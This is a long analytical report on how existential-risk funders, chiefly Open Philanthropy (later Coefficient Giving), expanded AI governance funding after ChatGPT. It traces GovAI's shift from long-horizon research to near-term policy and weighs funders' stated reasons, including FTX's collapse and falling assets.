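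The grants to the Simon Institute and Safe AI Forum are the most likely to have been prompted by a summit. Discussions about them probably began just after Bletchley, where governments showed that they would talk about catastrophic risks and that China would take part. Together, the two organisations received only about $2.6 million, equivalent to 4 per cent of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024.

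The Oxford grant came a month after the Paris summit but was probably not a response to it, since a four-year university programme would have been under discussion well before the summit met. The proposal for the zero-knowledge work at Illinois was probably under way by then too. Both grants fit the call for verification research that the scientists had made in Venice the previous September, although Open Philanthropy may have had the same idea independently.

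The institutes probably had a greater effect on private spending than the summits did, because they needed a steady supply of tests. The engineers who worked on the British institute's evaluations were clearly responding to it. The $25 million for agent benchmarks is less clearly a response to the institutes. Most of that money went out after they had opened, but Berger explained the original call for proposals as a way to understand the flood of new AI models and tools. Open Philanthropy might have paid for many of the same tests even if no government had wanted them. Canary came late enough that RAND could design it with the institutes in mind. Its three-year grant is about the same size as the American institute's budget for a single year.

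## Did funded work move from long-horizon research to near-term policy?

Near-term policy work grew substantially after ChatGPT and probably became the larger part of existential-risk funders' spending on AI governance. These funders also kept funding long-horizon research, which covers how advanced AI may develop and what strategy it calls for, and is not aimed at any current bill, rule or negotiation. Public grant lists do not separate the two, so the best evidence is what Open Philanthropy asked applicants to do and what one of its main grantees published.

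### Dafoe's research agenda

In 2018 Allan Dafoe, the director of GovAI, which was then part of the University of Oxford, wrote *AI Governance*, a guide for researchers entering the field. Dafoe (2018) asked them to imagine that a leading AI company expects to reach superhuman abilities, in areas such as persuasion or cyber-operations, within 6 to 24 months, and that nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. He saw the problem of AI governance as preparing for situations like this one and for AI's other high-stakes effects.

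He divided the field into three parts and compared them to the work of building a new city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI could do and when, and is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics covers the rival interests of companies, governments and the public, and is like a planner's dealings with developers and residents. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan.

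Most of the agenda consists of questions. One is whether AI will improve gradually or in jumps. A jump could happen if someone found a much better algorithm when the world already had a huge stock of computers, because developers could immediately run it on all that hardware. Another is what might start an AI race between great powers, and how they could get out of it.

Dafoe's 2018 paper makes few concrete proposals. Ideal governance takes up four of the 51 pages before the appendix, and about one of those four covers institutions and mechanisms. Dafoe also warned readers not to expect strong advice about which work to do first. That was reasonable when the subject seemed so distant. In a survey he cited, the median AI expert saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at every task within ten years, and about a 25 per cent chance within twenty. Nobody in 2018 could describe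 such a system well enough to draft a bill regulating it.

Even so, Dafoe wanted the research to reach governments eventually. Slides from one of his talks, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add a fourth heading, policy, which he defined as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. In the agenda he thanked Jaan Tallinn, Helen Toner, Jade Leung, Remco Zwetsloot and Luke Muehlhauser, among others. These five later founded, funded or ran much of the field's most practical work, so funders did not have to replace the people in the field to change what it did.

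Open Philanthropy's priorities in 2020 were similar, and it cited its grants to GovAI as an example of the research it wanted. But it was also willing to support grantees with no interest in transformative AI if their work was likely enough to improve how such AI turned out.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Muehlhauser had written Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its governance grants, including the admission that it had no concrete list of policy goals. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, he published one. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, wrote that "much has changed" and that many people had been asking him for such ideas. His twelve fall into four groups:

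| Subject | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Security features on advanced chips; tracking chips and licensing large clusters of them; a way to shut clusters down quickly |
| The most capable models | Export controls; a licence to develop them; strict information security; safety tests, some by independent auditors |
| Public research money | Funding for specific kinds of safety research; funding for defensive information security |
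| Law | Permission for rival companies to cooperate on safety; mandatory incident reports; clearer liability for harm |

Several of these ideas would give a government powers that no government then had. A licence for large clusters, for example, would let officials see who could train a dangerous model before anyone did. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the ideas the same month in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), with a note that Muehlhauser was not speaking for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's newsletter publicised the ideas in May.

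Long-horizon thinking still shaped the list. Muehlhauser wanted Congress to act soon, but he left out measures that would only slow AI down immediately, because he thought it more important to be able to slow it during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later.

He also said that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might turn out to do harm, and that, as far as he knew, none was detailed enough for a government to implement immediately. He ended by inviting people with useful skills or money to help develop them.

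### The request for proposals

In July 2024 Open Philanthropy published its first open request for proposals on AI governance. Applicants could seek money for work in six areas:

| Area | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|
| Technical governance | Tools that make rules workable, such as model tests, security standards and ways to check on a developer without exposing its secrets |
| Policy development | Government proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement |
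| Frontier company policy | Practices that leading AI companies could adopt, or that a government could require, such as outside audits |
| International governance | Routes to broad agreements, and better cooperation between the main states |
| Law | Legal tools, good drafting, and answers to questions about liability and antitrust |
| Strategic analysis | Threat models, and forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive and how fast it might then advance |

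Of the six areas, strategic analysis is plainly long-horizon, policy development and frontier company policy are plainly near-term, and the other three could be either. Policy development also fits the gap Muehlhauser had described the year before, since grants in that area would pay people to work out the missing details.

The inclusion of international governance is more surprising, because in 2023 Muehlhauser had left new global institutions off his list, having seen no proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He thought the United States should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to follow, as it had with its 2022 controls on chip exports. By the time of the request, governments had held summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay people to look for a multilateral approach.

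Open Philanthropy's first application form was supposed to take no more than an hour, and applicants could expect a reply within three weeks. Staff first considered whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk and whether the applicant had a good record and sound strategic judgement. They later examined the project's own risks and its cost. First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year, which suited established teams better than lone scholars, and Open Philanthropy preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders. Research applicants usually needed a specific audience in mind, and Coefficient Giving recommended asking whether any likely result would have "concrete implications for strategy or policy".

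AI work with no major bearing on catastrophic risk was ineligible for funding. The funder's reason for being in the field did not change after 2020.

When Open Philanthropy launched the request, it hoped to keep it open indefinitely. The funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed it on 25 January 2026, after about 18 months. It was pleased with the applications it had funded and expected its governance giving to keep growing that year, but it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling important gaps. The closure therefore shifted the choice of topics from applicants towards the funder.

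A grantee's work is better evidence of what a funder ends up paying for than a request for proposals, which is good evidence only of what the funder wants.

### GovAI in 2020 and 2025

GovAI is the best organisation to trace, because Open Philanthropy supported it before and after ChatGPT's release and it publishes annual lists of its output. Its *Annual Report 2020* lists 17 research publications and 12 articles, talks and other public works. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 28 publications and 8 other works.

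A simple rule can sort them. A work is near-term if its title or summary ties it to an AI decision that a government, company or other body already faced, such as how to apply a law, prepare for a summit or handle products already on sale. It is long-horizon if it deals with how advanced AI may develop or change the world, or what strategy that calls for, and has no such decision in view. Everything else is "other", including surveys, measurements and work on subjects besides AI. The rule gives these counts:

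| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 6 (21%) | 21 (58%) |
| Long-horizon | 11 (38%) | 7 (19%) |
| Other | 12 (41%) | 8 (22%) |
| Total | 29 | 36 |

Two of the six near-term works in 2020 were about a large AI conference's new requirement that researchers describe the possible effects of their work on society. Another was a response to a European Commission consultation. The long-horizon works included a chapter on superintelligent AI and a study of whether economic history points towards explosive growth. Many of the others reflected the academic interests of GovAI's staff, such as research on whether giving women the vote makes countries more peaceful.

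By 2025, the titles of GovAI's papers suggested that its researchers were focusing more on practical policy questions. They wrote about how the EU's AI Act might require companies to label the activity of AI agents, how outsiders could check that AI companies follow their own safety policies, and how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs. One report estimated that a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about as much in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States.

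Some of this work still dealt with catastrophe. Luca Righetti asked what companies' tests for dangerous biological knowledge imply about the chance of an attack. Righetti considered a scenario in which AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, equivalent to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The subject would have fitted into Dafoe's agenda, but the study counts as near-term because companies already run such tests and have to decide what to do about the results.

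Several classifications are debatable. Three of the 2025 papers propose technical rules for AI agents, such as ways to identify the person an agent is working for. They count as near-term because such agents already exist, but they are also preparation for much more capable ones. In 2020 GovAI proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise to share its profits if AI ever brought it a very large part of the world economy. That counts as long-horizon, although a company could have signed one immediately. A study of companies' intellectual property strategies counts as "other" but could be near-term.

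If all five choices are reversed, near-term work still rises, from 8 of 29 works (28 per cent) in 2020 to 18 of 36 (50 per cent) in 2025. Long-horizon work no longer falls, with 10 works in each year. The counts also give a short article the same weight as a long report, and treat a paper and an article on the same subject as two works.

GovAI's other activities also moved toward near-term policy. In 2020 it had a core team of nine researchers and held webinars with economists such as Daron Acemoğlu and Joseph Stiglitz. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, and its spending had almost doubled in a year, to $11.9 million. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, had helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. GovAI had also lent staff to the British government and the OECD and advised AI companies on their safety policies. Its three-month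 fellowships drew 18,000 applications, nearly twice as many as in 2024.

Changes at GovAI itself, as well as its funders, may have caused the shift. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that he left to advise Google DeepMind from the inside, and Ben Garfinkel took over. GovAI also left Oxford, where academic publications matter more than they do at a think tank. The shift was still under way two years after ChatGPT. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* lists plans for the following year that include new teams on threats and risk management, and more work written for US policymakers.

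Like GovAI, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) worked on near-term policy. It grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its director gave the European AI Office legal advice on the code of practice that Anderljung helped draft. Its American team wrote about how to bring technical experts into government during a national security crisis involving AI.

### The strategy research that continued

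Long-horizon research kept its funding. The May 2023 newsletter that publicised Muehlhauser's ideas also announced a contest, with prizes of up to $50,000, for essays on when human-level AI might arrive and whether it could cause an existential catastrophe (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Strategic analysis was one of the six areas in the 2024 request and stayed eligible until it closed.

The clearest case of long-horizon research that still attracts support is Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists research topics for 2026 that include AI-assisted coups, the government of outer space, and whether people could strike deals with AI systems to make a takeover less likely. Few legislators are looking for research on these topics, but Coefficient Giving and Longview both evaluated Forethought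 and recommended it to donors. Its basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, about a third of what GovAI spent in 2025.

Even Forethought was becoming more practical. It planned to work with AI companies on safeguards against coups, and to pass its work on military policy to organisations better placed to pursue it. GovAI kept some interest in long-term questions. In 2026 its home page featured a piece on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would compress years of progress into months.

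Several of the people who had done this thinking at Open Philanthropy left. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who had become its director of AI strategy, went to Carnegie California as a visiting scholar, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of the organization's longest-serving strategy researchers, left in 2025. Cotra had worded the definition of transformative AI in the 2020 account.

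Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, explained these departures in his 2026 letter by saying that more organisations could now house strategy work, and he named Forethought and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. He was sorry to lose his colleagues and glad to see the research thrive elsewhere, sometimes with Coefficient Giving's support. He was unlikely to write that the funder had lost interest in strategy, but the endorsement of Forethought supports his account.

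### The case for the shift

Muehlhauser made the practical argument for near-term work. People were asking him for policies, but he had none ready for a government to adopt, and he noted that "the political landscape sometimes shifts rapidly and unexpectedly". Someone therefore has to work out the details before a chance to pass a policy arises. A proposal to track advanced chips, for example, is of little use to a Senate office until someone has decided which chips it covers, which agency keeps the records and what happens to a company that loses a shipment.

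Garfinkel argues in GovAI's 2025 report that the world has changed. When GovAI began ten years earlier, he wrote, the idea that AI would transform the world was speculative. He now considers it settled and thinks the main question is what decision-makers can do about it. They often lack basic facts about what AI can do, a full picture of their options, and staff who understand the subject. On this view, long-horizon research was meant to lead to near-term work. Whether the case for concern had become stronger is a separate question, and Garfinkel has some stake in the answer because he runs an organisation that sells expertise to donors.

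*Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, appeared a month before the request for proposals and makes a related argument that governments have announced ambitious aims for AI without the tools or technical staff to carry them out. More research on grand strategy would not fix that. For example, a regulator that wants to limit large training runs needs a way to detect them.

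### The case against it

Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, doubts that most near-term proposals have been thought through. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh argued that some look excellent at first but fail "scenario scrutiny", which means following a policy step by step through a plausible future to see what it would do. Marsh found near-term policy for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks) confusing and was willing to make only two recommendations.

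One of Muehlhauser's ideas shows how a policy can fail such a test. He suggested export controls on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps as much as $1 billion could buy in 2023. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing, or $125 million worth at 2023 prices, and the control would not apply. The policy might still be worth having if officials could lower the threshold, but someone would have to think of that beforehand. Companies can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training would not count. One of GovAI's few long-horizon papers in 2025 was about how this change affects governance.

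Near-term work can also become obsolete for political reasons. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI only about 15 months after it was issued. The revocation would not have made a good analysis of great-power races any less useful.

Dafoe's advice to the young field in 2020, before the post-ChatGPT grants, gives a more general reason for caution. He thought researchers were so uncertain about both the technology and the geopolitics that they should build up a wide range of expertise. A field that follows the current agenda in Washington and Brussels will tend to hire experts on that agenda instead.

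Muehlhauser's change of view is perhaps the best evidence for the critics. In early 2022 he weakly favoured subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research. A year later, new strategy research had changed his mind, and he leaned towards thinking that such policies did net harm, partly because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. A think tank that spent that year working on a subsidy bill would have produced something its funder no longer wanted. The strategy research probably cost much less than the subsidies.

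The weight each side deserves depends on how soon politicians will act and how likely further strategy research is to reverse a recommendation. Liability rules and incident reports are fairly safe to develop early, since hearing about accidents is unlikely to leave regulators worse off. Export controls, subsidies and limits on computing power are riskier, because their effects depend on how fast AI advances and what rival countries do in response.

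Coefficient Giving seems to have missed its strategists after they left. In his 2026 letter, Berger described a large gap between a good theoretical paper on, say, using AI to do safety research and a plan for funding it. Coefficient Giving was considering rebuilding its AI research team that year to help close the gap. The need had become more pressing because its staff now planned to choose more of the projects themselves. When applicants propose the ideas, a funder can back several theories at once and see which succeeds, but to look for projects itself, it needs a view of what is missing.

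## What reasons did the largest funder give for expanding?

Berger gave Open Philanthropy's fullest public explanation in March 2024. He wrote that the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets and the sudden prominence of AI strengthened the case for spending more on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to roughly double that spending over the next few years. The increase covered pandemics as well as AI, and Berger did not say how much of it should go to governance. Open Philanthropy had also given the financial reasons in earlier statements, but it first mentioned AI's prominence in September 2023.

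### From a pause to a plan to double

Open Philanthropy first responded to the collapse of the FTX Future Fund by pausing most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism movement. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, expected it to have many more proposals to consider and to have to turn down a larger share of them. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also fallen, which left Moskovitz and Tuna with less to give.

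The pause ended around the turn of the year. In January 2023 Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that staff had set a new "bar", the minimum value for money a grant must offer. They ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. One grant ranked above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with a yearly budget that would use up the available money in 20 to 50 years. About 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's recent spending would have cleared the new bar easily. Another 30 per cent would have passed only under certain conditions, such as needing little investigation.

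Karnofsky nevertheless expected total spending on these areas to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. He also noted that spending could roughly double before it reached a rate that would use up the money within about 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore already knew it could afford to double its spending when Berger announced that aim 14 months later. Karnofsky did not mention ChatGPT or any new interest from politicians.

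Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy staff were reviewing how to divide money between catastrophic risks and everything else, which the organisation called global health and wellbeing. Through 2022, roughly 70 per cent had gone to health and wellbeing and 30 per cent to catastrophic risks. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger wrote that the decision to hold the review was made in autumn 2022, because work on catastrophic risks had matured enough to absorb more money and the fall in assets had made it harder to avoid choosing between causes. The dangers of AI were already in the news when Open Philanthropy publicised his account on 25 May 2023, but he did not list them among the reasons for the review. This omission proves little, because the decision probably came before ChatGPT.

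The review produced a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz, who had recently become more involved in Open Philanthropy's decisions. Open Philanthropy aimed to double its catastrophic-risk spending and decided to cut its donations to charities recommended by GiveWell from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. It planned to maintain or increase its other work on health and animal welfare.

Berger did not say exactly when the review ended, but an unrelated mistake he described suggests a rough date. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run a programme on lead poisoning, but it waited for the review to settle its budgets. It gave lead its own budget six months later. If Open Philanthropy had made its main decisions by then, it made them before the Bletchley summit and before Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Berger cites those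 institutes as evidence that AI policy had become more tractable, so some of his evidence may have appeared after the decision it supports. The timing is uncertain because Open Philanthropy could have approved the lead programme before finishing the rest of the review.

### Why FTX's collapse made the next dollar worth more

Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars in the long run, mainly to reduce catastrophic risks. Berger called that forecast very wrong in hindsight. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropic money for these risks fell by more than half.

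A smaller total makes each remaining dollar more useful, provided that funders choose the best projects first. If half the money disappears, some good projects lose their funding, and the next dollar can support one of them instead of a mediocre project. Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns where it has no clear data, which makes the size of this effect easy to calculate.

Let *F* be the total funding for a field, and let *k* stand for how good the field's opportunities are. The value of all the funding is then:

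value = *k* ln *F*

The value of one more dollar is the derivative of this expression, *k*/*F*. If *F* halves, that value doubles, because *k*/(*F*/2) = 2*k*/*F*.

For example, if *k* is 1,000 units and funders expect to spend $200 million a year, another $1 million is worth about 1,000/200 = 5 units. If a funder that provided $100 million of that yearly total collapses, another $1 million is worth about 1,000/100 = 10 units. The value of a large grant slightly less than doubles, because the grant itself uses up some of the best opportunities. A $10 million grant would have added 1,000 × ln(210/200), or 49 units, before the collapse, and would add 1,000 × ln(110/100), or 95 units, after it.

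This calculation also explains how Open Philanthropy could raise its bar and still want to spend more. In the example, a grant worth 6 units per $1 million was worth funding before the collapse. Afterwards, funding it would leave less money for projects worth 10 units per $1 million. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue in Oxford, when FTX was promising huge sums and money seemed abundant. The purchase would not have met the new bar, and Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell.

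The formula assumes that a 1 per cent increase in funding is worth the same to a small field as to a large one. It also assumes that the Future Fund's money was about as useful as anyone else's, which is doubtful given how quickly the fund approved many of its grants. When Karnofsky announced the pause, one reader argued that the people, ideas and judgement in the field had not changed, so money should now achieve more than usual. Another warned that support from the FTX Future Fund did not prove that a project was good. Finally, the formula assumes that *k* stays the same, although a fraud by the movement's most famous donor could have driven away talented people or made officials less willing to listen.

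The calculation also depends on the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's forecast. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, but the fund had given away only a tiny fraction of that when it collapsed. If the forecast was badly wrong, then even before the collapse revealed the mistake, the next dollar was worth more than Open Philanthropy thought.

Some evidence suggests that staff applied this reasoning to individual grants. According to a second-hand account posted under Berger's review, a project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in early 2023 when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $200,000. Open Philanthropy then offered enough for the smaller of two possible budgets, minus the $200,000. A funder that subtracts other funders' contributions from its own grants would probably give more when one of them leaves.

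However, FTX's collapse is a weak explanation for the growth in AI governance funding. The formula applies equally to pandemics, technical AI research and AI policy. Only about 15 per cent of the money the Future Fund had committed by June 2022 was for AI of any kind, so replacing its grants would not have required a large new programme on AI policy.

### Why a fall in assets favoured catastrophic risks

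Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, then recovered about half of the loss, which left them roughly 25 per cent below their level at the end of 2021. Berger gave this decline as a reason for expanding, arguing that a poorer funder should cut health spending first because health grants differ less in value.

For example, the funder might be considering ten health grants worth 101, 102 and so on up to 110 units per $1 million, and ten catastrophic-risk grants worth 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. If it raises its bar from 100 to 105, four of the health grants fall below it but only one of the catastrophic-risk grants does. A small change in the bar therefore affects a lot of health funding and very little catastrophic-risk funding.

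Open Philanthropy's own figures suggest that the contrast was less sharp in practice. It roughly doubled the bar for health grants, which now had to buy about a year of healthy life for every $50. But it also raised the bar for catastrophic-risk grants a great deal, and Karnofsky's best guess was that 45 per cent of recent spending in that portfolio would not have met the new bar.

The FTX and asset arguments also partly offset each other. In the invented example, FTX's collapse raises the value of the next $1 million for catastrophic risks from 5 units to 10. Suppose the next $1 million for health was also worth 5 units. If the health bar doubles, that money is also worth 10 units, and the funder has no reason to move it. This is only a rough check, because Open Philanthropy has not published a common scale for the two portfolios, but it suggests that the case for doubling needed more than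 FTX's collapse and the fall in assets.

The missing element is probably growth in the field. Berger estimated that the opportunities above Open Philanthropy's bar had been growing by around 50 per cent a year because more people were working on catastrophic risks. This growth corresponds to a larger *k* in the formula. If the bar stays fixed, total funding should grow as fast as *k*. It would double in about 1.7 years at 50 per cent a year, and in just over three years at 25 per cent, which is still "a few". Berger thought the growth might already be slowing. He had not decided whether, if it did, Open Philanthropy would lower its bar or move the money to other causes.

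### What AI's prominence added

Berger called the surge of interest in AI a more complicated consideration than the others, and he judged it by Open Philanthropy's usual three criteria.

The risks now received much more attention, but other philanthropists still gave very little money to address them, so the field remained neglected. This combination can make a field more attractive to a funder. For example, a think tank that nobody would listen to in 2020 might have several officials asking for its advice in 2023, but still have no other funder to pay its staff.

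On tractability, Berger pointed to new legislation, high-level international meetings, and safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. He also thought the range of policies people considered possible had widened significantly. This is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window, and is the only part of the review that gives political opportunity as a reason to spend more.

The new models changed some Open Philanthropy staff's views of AI's importance more than others'. Some of Berger's colleagues had already thought such breakthroughs likely, so they learned little from the new models. Berger came to expect AI to transform society more than he had before, and he therefore put more weight on avoiding a bad outcome. His change of mind may have mattered more than a specialist's would have, because he had overseen the health and wellbeing side until July 2023, when he became sole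 chief executive and took responsibility for both portfolios during the review. He did not quantify the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much money it moved.

Open Philanthropy (2023) had given the same reason half a year earlier, in a September hiring notice. It wrote that it was looking at "more opportunities in a space with less total funding", after interest in AI risk had boomed worldwide and the available money had fallen. It had turned down promising projects because nobody had time to investigate them.

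Open Philanthropy wrote in its job descriptions that its governance team aimed to give more than $100 million a year. That was more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on all AI safety work in 2023. One recruit would lead US policy advocacy and probably direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, through grants, lobbyists and media campaigns.

The team was already too small before ChatGPT. In answers that Open Philanthropy's staff posted in October 2023, Muehlhauser explained that he had led governance grantmaking since about 2019. For several years he was so unsure of the right strategy that he did not want to hire people whose jobs might soon disappear. He later wished he had started hiring by 2021, and by 2022 he had far more work than he could do. Some of the later growth was therefore a delayed response to existing demand. Because the team was short-staffed, the small rise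 in grants in 2023 is also poor evidence that ChatGPT had no effect.

### How the stated reasons changed

Set out by date, Open Philanthropy's statements look like this:

| Date | Reasons given | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | FTX's collapse, lower share prices, a growing field | Pause most new commitments |
| January 2023 | The same | Raise the bar, but keep spending level or increase it |
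| May 2023 | More mature fields, lower assets | Review the split between causes |
| September 2023 | Less money in the field, more projects after the boom of interest in AI risk | Hire more grantmakers |
| March 2024 | FTX's collapse, lower assets, AI's prominence | Aim to double catastrophic-risk spending |

Berger's account of the financial reasons is credible, because Karnofsky gave much the same ones at the time, when nobody knew how the review would end. It is harder to tell whether AI's prominence tipped the decision or only added to the case for a plan that staff already favoured. By March 2024, Politico and others had criticised Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy, which gave Berger a reason to present the expansion as a matter of cost-effectiveness. But he also admitted errors, including his own failure to object to the purchase of Wytham Abbey.

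He also played down the change, writing that after all the turmoil, Open Philanthropy's plans for the two portfolios were still within the range it had given publicly over the years. On that view, the expansion was partly a return to earlier plans, and a full explanation has to start well before 2022.

### What other funders said

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its method and amounts but did not explain why it expanded. Its S-Process applies diminishing returns to each applicant separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected to distribute $21.29 million from its round in the second half of 2023, slightly above its highest forecast. However, $9.62 million of that came through Lightspeed Grants, and the round itself recommended only $9.16 million, close to the lowest forecast.

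The round's grants to policy groups included $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and $402,000 from Jaan Tallinn for an AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. GovAI received $5,000. Donors' priorities guide the Survival and Flourishing Fund's assessors but do not bind them, so the grants may not match Tallinn's priorities exactly.

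In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a spring 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn compared AI progress to a drive towards a cliff. He said the danger had once been an abstract argument, but people were now "starting to see the shape of the cliff through the fog". He had accepted the argument in about 2009, and recent progress made his fear more concrete, much as it did for Berger. He did not connect this to the size of his donations.

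Tallinn's pledges provide a rough test of whether wealth explains his giving. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reported that he had pledged to give 20,000 times the lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether that year. The price was $1,190.03, so he had pledged $23.8 million. He gave $44 million, about 85 per cent more. The pledge therefore cannot explain the size of his giving in 2023, though he may have been able to exceed it because his other assets had done well.

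Longview Philanthropy noticed more interest in AI safety among donors in 2023 and expected donations to rise, but this was not a reason for Longview to change its own priorities. The small-donor fund it advises, the Longtermism Fund, had little effect on total funding. In August 2023 the Longtermism Fund (2023) announced $220,000 for governance work at the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, as well as grants for technical AI research, biosecurity and nuclear risk.

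### What the rival explanations predict

Open Philanthropy did not say which of its reasons for expanding was decisive, and several of them appeared within a year of one another. The pattern of grants can help separate them, because each reason implies a different time for funding to grow and a different place for it to go. The reasons can also combine, since a shortage of staff, for example, could delay a response to any of the others.

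| Explanation | When grants should grow | What they should pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Political opportunity | Soon after governments show interest, with a slowdown when they lose it | Detailed proposals, advocacy and government placements, in countries that are about to act |
| New arguments | After an argument changes funders' minds, whatever governments are doing | Whatever the argument recommends, which may be long-horizon research |
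| New evidence about AI | After striking advances, and for as long as they continue | Technical and governance work alike, especially tests of new models |
| FTX's collapse | From early 2023, levelling off once other funders have filled the gap | The Future Fund's former grantees and similar projects, including biosecurity |
| Donor wealth | When share and cryptocurrency prices rise, with cuts when they fall | Most of the causes a donor already supports |
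| Staff capacity | Some months after new grantmakers start work | The subjects those grantmakers know, including projects that had been waiting for attention |

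## Were there new arguments for funding AI governance after ChatGPT?

The main reasons existential-risk funders give for fearing advanced AI all predate ChatGPT, but their view of regulation changed. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, thought in 2016 that regulating AI would probably do no good and might do harm. By April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its governance programme, had a list of regulations he tentatively favoured. Most of the ideas on such lists also predated ChatGPT. The new evidence from the models of 2023 was mainly about how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

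### Four ways to change a funder's mind

Imagine a foundation that has never paid for flood defences in a certain town. An engineer might give it a new argument by pointing out that the town's sea wall would trap river water in the streets. If the river rose higher one winter than ever before, that would be new evidence for an old argument. The foundation might also notice that most residents now believe in the danger, but this should sway it only if the residents know something it doesn't. Or the council might set a date to vote on a new barrier, which would make a grant for an engineering plan more valuable without making a flood more likely.

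These changes often come together, because an event alarms the public, who then press politicians to act. Much the same happened with AI in 2023, so the best way to look for a new argument is to compare what funders wrote before and after ChatGPT's release.

### The case before ChatGPT

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. He cited a survey of leading researchers on AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median year they gave for a 10 per cent chance of such AI was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he gave the survey little weight, because he believed respondents had answered without much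 reflection. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were his close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and acknowledged the risk in doing so. Open Philanthropy later called the view that AI might transform the world within decades "very contentious".

Karnofsky's companion piece, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assessed the problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify acting on a 10 per cent chance. He knew of no private funder apart from Elon Musk working on the problem on a large scale. He was most doubtful about tractability, since transformative AI might well be more than 100 years away and early work could easily be futile.

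He objected to regulation at that time because it might slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, and might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that paying people to study the misuse of AI would give them an incentive to draw attention to it and so provoke bad laws. He was still interested in funding institutions that could judge whether regulation was advisable, even if they spent the foreseeable future arguing against it.

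By 2020 Open Philanthropy was unsure about regulation and about whether speeding up AI would be good. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative by increasing economic growth, but it would leave less time to prepare.

The argument that AI is dangerous became considerably stronger over the next two years. In 2016 Karnofsky had the rough impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take measures to prevent it. In July 2022 his colleague Ajeya Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead using the most straightforward methods. Open Philanthropy's guide to staff writings includes her essay and Karnofsky's 2021 series on why this century could be the most important in history, both of which came out before ChatGPT.

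### The case in 2023 and 2024

The later case comes mainly from Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas of April 2023 and from the request for proposals that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published in July 2024. Its premises compare with the earlier ones as follows:

| Premise | 2016 to 2020 | 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI may come soon | At least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 | AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years |
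| It could cause a catastrophe | Through misuse or accidents | Through misuse or loss of control |
| Few others pay to prevent one | No other large private funder except Musk | Probably under $200 million a year from all philanthropists, against about $10 billion for climate change |
| Government action would help | Probably not (2016); hard to tell (2020) | Probably, if it takes certain forms |

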